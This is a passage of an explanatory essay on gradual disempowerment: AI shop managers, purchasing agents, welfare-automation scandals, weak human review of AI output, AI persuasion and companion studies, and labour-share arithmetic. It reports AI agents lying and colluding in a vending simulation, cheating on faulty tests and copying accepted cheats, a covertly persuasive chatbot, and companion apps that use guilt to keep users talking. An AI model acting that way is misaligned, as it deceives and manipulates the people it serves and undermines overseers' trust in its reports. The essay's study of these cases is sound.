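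The first AI shopkeeper sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, because companies don't need an AI to be perfect before they adopt it, and in some cases it only has to compete with people at a lower cost.

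Newer models helped the second version, but so did better tools and stricter procedures. One of the most effective changes made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A company could make such changes under any cap.

Adding an AI supervisor helped much less. Anthropic appointed a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the supervisor tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

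Luna had wider powers, including a corporate card and the right to choose staff. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI.

The dismissal in the headline involved much less delegation. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it, so Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, acknowledged that a human manager might have dismissed the worker sooner.

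Thirteen days after the shop opened, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue and a new book club. Five months later, revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes several press reports. A clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

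Petersson is more optimistic about simpler businesses. He doubts that people can run a vending machine much better than AI can, and he guessed that AI was two years away from running something like Walmart (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a commercial interest in such predictions, since his company has since opened a waiting list for software that would let other people hand their businesses to AI agents.

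Luna also runs on a model well below the current best. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a simulated vending business for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, compared with about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, but a real shop also has to attract people off the street.

More capable agents can cause different problems. The office shopkeepers were too generous, whereas Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded in the simulation, according to a TechCrunch summary quoted in LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026). Andon Labs tells agents that it will judge them only on their final bank balance. The case for gradual disempowerment includes a similar worry, that AI will win important roles by pursuing its instructions more ruthlessly than people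 do.

A shop loses money from many of its own mistakes, so competition should slow the handover of whole businesses to weak AI. An ordinary owner who lost $40,000 in five months would probably have replaced Luna. Competition protects rejected job applicants much less, because an employer loses little by rejecting them.

### Agents that buy for people

Consumers can now delegate purchases too. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts a user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within six weeks, according to a Taiwanese report (林, 2026, *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成*).

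People still have to approve most of these purchases. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund once the user approves. American subscribers approve purchases through a digital wallet (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). For each payment, they must check the item, total and card, then confirm with their face or fingerprint (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款*, 2026).

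The agents make enough mistakes to need these checks. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks with messy files and conflicting information. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. 林 reports that on a task that involved paying bills, agents suggested a duplicate or wrong payment in 40.3% of attempts. Users who check the total will notice a duplicate only if they remember the first payment, and many people want an agent to keep track of such things for them.

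The user also gives approval only after the agent has chosen which shops to search and which products to leave out. This matters for gradual disempowerment because consumer demand is one of the main ways people influence the economy. An agent that looks for a cheaper internet contract probably strengthens its user's position, since many people never compare prices. But if most buyers let an agent draw up the shortlist, sellers will have more reason to cater to how the agents choose, and the companies that run the agents will influence what people buy.

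Users could also approve a budget instead of each purchase. Anthropic tried something like this in an experiment where Claude agents traded with one another on behalf of employees. One employee let their agent spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it picked 19 ping-pong balls.

### When agents learn from each other's shortcuts

Companies that use many agents often have them build on one another's work, which can spread bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent was told to write a program without cheating, but one of the tests used to check the program was faulty, so only a program that cheated could pass.

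In one experiment, 7% of AI agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat and marked it as rejected, about a third of the agents that saw a rejected cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose an insurer's AI agents share a record of settled claims, and an automatic check accepts any file with a completed damage estimate. If one agent fills in a plausible figure without looking at the photographs, others may do the same. Every file would pass, and the insurer might learn of the problem only when customers complained.

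Vaid used released models whose weights stayed fixed, so a model that behaved well in tests before a cap could behave worse afterwards just because a company put it in a team. But the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The experiments covered only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary offices.

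### Robodebt

Governments have already handed decisions to software far weaker than any language model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015 and expanded in 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight.

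Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so calculate that she had A$13,000 of unreported income in the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

Before Robodebt, officials also used averaging, but they checked discrepancies by hand and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the agency sent people letters asking them to prove the figure wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. The agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In the insurer's terms, the government saved the cost of checking and moved the cost of errors to people who were often poor.

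A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government kept using the method on everyone else and did not appeal the rulings, so no higher court considered the question.

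The scheme collapsed after people challenged it in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from a legal aid service, and stopped relying on averaging alone. It agreed to refunds in 2020 and settled a class action. After a change of government in 2022, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

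### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk and selected those with high scores for checking. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then reviewed the selected applications but could not see why the model had scored them highly.

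The software caused less of the harm here than in Australia. Officials also ran fraud investigations without it, and they applied the law so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and has since recognised more than 40,000.

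The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the strict interpretation for years and changed its position only in October 2019. By then a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had spent years getting documents out of the tax authority. A parliamentary inquiry reported an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Voters had less effect, as the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later. Many parents waited years for compensation.

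### What the two cases imply for stronger AI

These cases show that governments can replace officials' judgement on a large scale without capable AI. A treaty that limited training to 10²⁴ FLOP, or even withdrew existing models, would not prevent another Robodebt, because the scheme depended on a government that wanted savings and people who found it hard to fight back.

People got both decisions reversed, which counts against the idea that handing over authority soon becomes permanent. Their institutions still worked without the software. Judges could overrule it, reporters could publish what they found, and a new government could order an inquiry.

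Robodebt was also unusually easy to challenge, because the same wrong calculation affected hundreds of thousands of people. Once a court had examined one case, the same reasoning applied to the rest. A language model that decided as many cases might make a different mistake in each, which would make a class action harder to bring. The model could write a reason for every decision, which Robodebt did not, but the stated reason might not be the real one. On the other hand, a language model that read the student's payslips would probably have noticed that she worked for only half the year. Better AI could therefore harm fewer people but make it harder for those it harms to prove their case.

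### How agencies use AI now

US government use of AI has grown rapidly from a small base, according to official inventories. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32 to 282. A wider federal inventory, published in December 2024, listed more than 1,700 uses. Agencies classed 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting people's rights or safety.

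These figures are counts of projects, not decisions. A tool that transcribes meetings, a system that selects benefit claims for investigation, and Robodebt would each count as one project.

Governments often know little about their own systems. In March 2025 a British parliamentary committee found that departments had published only 33 entries in a register meant to record the algorithms they use in decisions. AI is also getting easier for governments to buy. According to *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026), a federal deal giving American agencies 40% off Claude was extended in October 2026 to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. A town may use its subscription only to draft letters, but it could also use it to help decide who gets a permit.

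Since April 2025, American policy has set extra rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test these systems, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and senior officials can waive the requirements. Rules like these might have stopped Robodebt if the agency had admitted that the software was making the decision.

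### What keeps people involved

Liability gives an organisation a reason to check its AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about a refund. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. In the insurer example, this kind of liability raises the share of the damage that the insurer pays. Liability works best when customers can prove what happened and the claim is worth pursuing.

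Liability is harder to apply when several companies' agents work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that agents already make many decisions that no person reviews, and argue that the law must be able to trace every action to a human. They propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI would run, with a digital certificate for each of its actions. This would make it clear whom to sue. It would also give companies a legal way to remove people from management, which existing law sometimes prevents. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

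Licensing keeps people involved more directly. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Unless lawmakers change the rules, a hospital cannot replace all its licensed prescribers with AI, however good the model is.

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them significantly. Where an exception applies, they can usually still ask for a person to review the decision. Courts have looked at whether human reviewers had a real role. Uber told an Amsterdam court that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it removed from its app for suspected fraud, but in 2023 the appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

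All of these protections take time and money. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, and recommends deliberately keeping some decisions slow. The argument concerns AI much more capable than today's and relies on a simulation, but Robodebt removed human judgement for similar reasons with much simpler technology.

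### Whether someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day still decides

A clerk who reviews 40 drafts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. At 400 drafts she has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to confirm a name and an address but not to read a disputed claim. At 4,000 she has about seven seconds.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common procedures and took place after patients had received care. The doctors were licensed and legally responsible, so a rule like California's would not have helped unless it also gave them time to read the files.

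People tend to trust a computer's suggestion, so more time alone does not solve the problem. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
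| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reject a wrong suggestion from AI, but even they were wrong in more than half of those cases. If employers stop hiring beginners because AI does their work, they may eventually have fewer people with the experience to catch its mistakes.

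People also tend to follow AI recommendations in hiring. In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates with help from AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

A better model can make its human reviewers less accurate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess CVs with the help of AI of different quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the poorer one. So it may not be safe for companies to delegate decisions once a model is right most of the time, because reviewers then pay less attention.

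In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies can make things worse by making a flawed system look safe and giving officials someone to blame. An agency that would never let software decide alone may be willing to use it if an official signs off on its decisions, even when that review is cursory.

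Some arrangements give the reviewer a better chance of making her own judgment. She could record her answer before she sees the AI's, though this saves much less labour. An office could also let the AI handle simple cases alone and have people judge the difficult ones, if the office can tell them apart. Neither arrangement works if the reviewer has to justify every disagreement with the AI to a manager who is counting cases per hour.

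An office can also test whether its clerks are really deciding by slipping 100 drafts with known mistakes into the 10,000 they review in a month. If the clerks catch 90, they are still judging the cases, but if they catch only five, the AI is making the decisions, even if the clerks formally approve them. The rate at which clerks overrule the AI is a poorer guide, because a rate near zero could mean either that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading the drafts.

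## How current AI shapes culture and opinion

Reviewers at work often follow an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. AI could influence people similarly outside work, because it now helps write, choose and discuss much of what they read and watch.

Ideas spread when people repeat them, and practices that harmed their followers have tended to die out with the communities that kept them. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that AI can weaken this safeguard by making stories, images and music in place of people, selecting which works reach an audience, and replacing the friends, teachers and opponents people discuss ideas with.

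Suppose two people write about a proposed flood barrier. One sets out the costs fairly, and the other angrily accuses officials of failing to protect the town. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks shows the second post to more people. Other writers copy its tone, and a chatbot that searches the web then finds mostly angry posts to summarise, even though nobody set out to make the town angrier.

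AI output can also end up in the training data of later models. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew out a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Stories about it spread online, and researchers later found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. A training-compute cap would slow this loop because developers would train fewer large models on new web pages, but existing models could still search those pages.

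### Recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms already select posts for billions of people, mainly by predicting what each user will click, watch or share. Most are much simpler than a leading language model, so AI does not have to be very capable to take over selection. It is less clear how much these algorithms' choices change what people think.

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

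Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among people who had previously used the time-ordered feed, those assigned to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

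In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to improve social media feeds. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension used five algorithms to change which posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It used language models to find, for example, posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. In a sample of 9,386 people, the algorithms reduced hostility between party supporters by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small compared with the ordinary differences between people. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, which is how much it has typically widened every two and a half years.

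These experiments could miss the largest effect because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. A politician writes for her whole audience, so she has no reason to change her style for so few, but she would if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, partly for this reason. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) examines how such feedback builds up over time. In its controlled experiment, audiences became more polarised when rankings combined personalisation with a reward for engagement.

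### How much AI-made content people see

AI makes a large share of new content, but people read and hear much less of it than that share suggests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

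The share was 27.5% on the least central sites, meaning those with the fewest important links to them, such as a German hair salon's. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites, including Wikimedia and the European Union's. Visokay and colleagues didn't measure readership, but central sites probably have far more readers per page. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. Both studies count text that a person wrote and AI only revised.

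The gap between what AI makes and what people choose is much wider in music. By July 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of those submitted each day to Deezer, a French streaming service. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, reports that they accounted for little of what people streamed. One reason is that Deezer excludes them from its recommendations. It had detected and excluded more than 42 million by October, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

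Some AI tracks still reach listeners without their knowledge. Deezer (2026) checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October, and about 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a survey across eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But AI tracks could still be a small share of the songs in these playlists. If each new subscriber had 200 songs, with AI tracks spread among them at random, an AI share of only 0.4% would be enough for 57% of subscribers to have at least one. The true share could be higher if a few listeners have many AI tracks.

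AI video may reach people more easily. In 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos the site showed it were AI-generated. The account had no viewing history, so the result is weak evidence of what regular users watch.

### Persuasion in experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI systems argue for the same British policies in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically took 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed these ratings, compared with an unrelated chat.

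| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best amateurs from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, at human speed and length | About 9.7 points |
| AI, without limits | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000.

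AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Participants could hardly tell the false claims from the true ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

AI also did better when money was at stake. People gave a charity 7 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to professional fundraisers than after an unrelated chat, and 21 pence more after talking to AI.

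Five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who wanted lasting influence would probably have to repeat the conversation.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in such experiments agree to discuss politics with a stranger, which few chatbot users do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural situation. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it, rewarding them for weekly tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, the voters chose their own topics. Some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others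 used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero, though a more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a small effect.

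The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, doing so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of people never saw it mentioned. Passing mentions also had little effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Users rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

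These results suggest that how many people an AI reaches matters more than how skillfully it argues. If one voter in 20 had an open conversation that shifted their support by 21 points, average support would move by about 1 point (21 × 0.05), as much as from two months of covert argument with everybody. But people rarely seek out such conversations. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ever have such a conversation is higher, since most users have many conversations.

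Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world. But some American campaigns are starting to use AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

The covert experiment is reassuring about the risk of a company secretly pushing one policy, but less so about gradual disempowerment, because it tested one opinion for two months. If a few models frame most questions for most people over decades, small effects could build up, and there would be no unaffected group for comparison. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew from week to week, which is some evidence against such a build-up.

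### When users hand over their own judgement

Chatbots can also gain influence without any attempt at persuasion, because people ask them what to think or do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, and Duvenaud is a co-author.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically her own, or acts against her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered if GPS still lets her go where she wants. Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm, using a Claude model to rate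 conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Severe example | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | About 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | User trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.08% | About 0.5% | None detected |
| Actions | User hands over decisions across many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.08% | About 0.9% | 0.018% |

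The figures in the column for moderate or severe potential are approximate. Each is the number of such conversations that the researchers sorted into groups, divided by 1.5 million. Asking whether to send a message now would count as mild potential, while regularly asking what to do about important decisions would count as moderate.

Severe cases are rare, but if people had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. In some conversations, Claude agreed that a user was the target of an organised conspiracy. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, often saying "it wasn't me".

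The rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If people used the same model more for personal advice and less for programming, the overall rate would rise.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users chose to rate. The cause could be the models, users' growing trust or a change in who gives ratings. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a developer could make the problem worse by post-training an existing model to earn good ratings.

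Sharma and colleagues connect this to gradual disempowerment through competition. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI alone. Suppose a member of parliament has AI write her speeches, which lets her speak twice as often as her rivals. The speeches drift from what she believes, but they win attention, so her rivals start using AI for theirs. The members are all still human, but they end up debating positions they do not quite hold.

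AI's effects on individual users would reduce people's collective influence only if they pushed many people in the same direction. If AI strengthens one user's suspicion of her neighbour and another's belief that he is a prophet, both are worse off, but society as a whole does not move towards any particular view. The most common cause of distorted beliefs in the study was AI flattering users' existing views, which mostly pushes people in different directions. AI's moral verdicts are more worrying, because a model may give the same one to millions of people.

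### AI companions

Users who were strongly attached to Claude showed more signs of distorted beliefs and actions. Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are designed to create attachment. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and about half used one regularly.

Researchers disagree about whether AI companions reduce loneliness. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In a four-week trial of 981 people run by MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use.

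De Freitas and colleagues also examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In roughly 40%, the app used tactics to keep them talking, such as guilt or a hint that it had more to tell them. In follow-up experiments, such replies made people stay longer. All of this research used models from 2025 or earlier, so a company can hold a lonely person's attention, and profit from it, without a better model.

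### Whether disempowerment starts with culture

Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces people from making, selecting and debating culture, until culture no longer mainly serves them and they cannot tell that this has happened. *Memetic Capture* calls culture the entry point of disempowerment. People notice when they lose their jobs or their votes stop counting, but because culture shapes what people want, they might never notice a cultural loss that also changed what they want. The altered culture would then distort politics, which would distort the rules for business.

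Some evidence suggests that people fail to notice AI's influence. Most streaming users believed they had no AI music, and most users who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement showed no regret. But people seem to notice the general trend. In Deezer's survey, 69% saw fully AI-generated music as a threat to musicians' livelihoods, 80% wanted labels on AI music, and only 17% said they trusted AI. Because people worry about AI in general, they could still object to its influence even though they often miss particular cases.

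Sahoo also writes that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim goes well beyond the experimental evidence. Switching between ranked and time-ordered feeds on Meta's platforms and X had no detectable effect on hostility between parties, and the feeds that Stray and colleagues redesigned reduced it only slightly.

The claim that disempowerment starts with culture is the weakest part of the argument. Robodebt took decisions away from officials without Australians' values changing first. Employers have hired fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI, while most people remain wary of the technology. Disempowerment can evidently begin in government or the economy, although people might be slower to resist it if their culture had grown used to AI.

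Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that weights works by the attention they get. This is a better measure than counting new works. Human musicians no longer make most of the tracks uploaded to Deezer, but they still get most of the attention.

### Whether this needs stronger AI or only wider use

Most of the cultural mechanism of disempowerment requires only wider use of existing AI. Simple algorithms already select what people see, and the models that beat human debaters are older than the best ones available now. Those models already write faster than any person, but few people choose to argue with them. Having more conversations would increase their influence more than making better arguments would, especially since the effects of each conversation fade. Reliance on chatbots could also grow if more people took personal problems to the ones they already have.

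Replacing human artists may take better AI, because listeners still mostly choose music made by people. A training-compute cap might not prevent that improvement. Music generators probably take far less compute to train than leading language models, so developers could keep improving them while staying below 10²⁴ FLOP. They could also post-train existing models on data about what audiences finish and share.

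The mechanism can therefore operate in all three cases, even where governments withdraw the largest models. The measured effects on opinion are still too small to show a lasting loss of human influence, but wider use could make them larger without any new model. Rules on how platforms select content would probably limit these effects more than a cap on training. Deezer, for example, reduced the reach of AI music by changing what it recommends, even as the number of AI tracks kept growing.

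## How much delegation would disempower people

In 1850 more than half of American workers farmed, and today fewer than two in a hundred do. Machines took over most farm work without disempowering people, because employers and governments still needed people for other things. So counting the tasks AI takes over cannot show how much influence people would lose. The loss depends on how much the economy, the state and culture still rely on people, and on whether people could take back what they had handed over.

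### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Automation it would take | Absolute disempowerment | Automation it would take |
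|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on shares or benefits, and AI makes most spending decisions | Most paid work, physical as well as mental | AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials | Nearly all work, by AI that controls its own money |
| State | Elections continue, but AI drafts, interprets and carries out the laws | Most official paperwork and advice | The government no longer needs people and treats them as an obstacle | Policing and armed force as well |
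| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins, and AI chooses most of what people see | Most making and selecting of content | AI systems make culture mainly for one another | Most of the audience as well |

Kulveit and colleagues define these outcomes by what people could no longer do, so the levels of automation in the table are inferences from the mechanisms they describe. For culture, they compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries they live in.

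Absolute disempowerment might not look like ordinary poverty. If AI made thinking cheap while land and energy became expensive, a person could have endless personalised entertainment but be unable to afford to heat her home.

In a simplified model in the January 2025 paper, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. If AI permitted under the cap stopped well short of those last tasks, wages in this model might never collapse, but people's share of total income could still fall a long way.

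### What losing office pay would do to the labour share

Suppose the labour share is 60% and white-collar workers earn 60% of all wages. AI then eliminates a quarter of white-collar pay, and nobody who loses a job finds another. Total output stays the same, so the money goes to the owners of companies instead. The labour share falls by:

60% × 60% × 25% = 9 percentage points

That leaves 51%. If three quarters of white-collar pay disappears, the fall is 27 points and the labour share is 33%.

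The assumption that white-collar workers earn 60% of wages is about right for the United States, but only if "white-collar" is defined broadly. In May 2025, managers, business and finance staff, health practitioners and teachers held 26% of jobs and earned about 40% of all pay, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Clerical, computing, engineering, science, legal and arts workers held another 20% of jobs, according to the bureau's *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. Office clerks earn less than the average worker and engineers earn more. If this second set of workers earns about the average wage overall, it adds 20% of pay, for a total of 60%.

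This total includes nurses, surgeons and primary school teachers, whose jobs AI on a computer could not take over completely. Office workers other than health practitioners and teachers earn about 44% of all pay.

The American labour share has also fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, and Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* reports 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. These figures cover businesses outside farming, while the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use covers the whole economy, so part of the difference comes from the definition.

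| Starting point | A quarter of the pay disappears | Three quarters | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60%, white-collar workers earn 60% of pay | 51% | 33% | 24% |
| Labour share 52.8%, office workers earn 44% of pay | 47% | 35% | 30% |

The loss of a quarter is slightly more than Patel expected from AI that stopped improving. In the example, the labour share falls by 9 points, which would not be new. The American share has already fallen by 11 points since early 2000, when it was 63.9%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 67.8% to 58.4%, between 1987 and 2019. Earlier periods of technological progress also reduced labour's share of income, according to *What is Work For?* (2026). American workers may have lost bargaining power over these decades, but they still vote, strike and change governments, so a fall of 9 points is probably not enough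 to disempower people. The Bureau's records contain no fall as large as 27 points.

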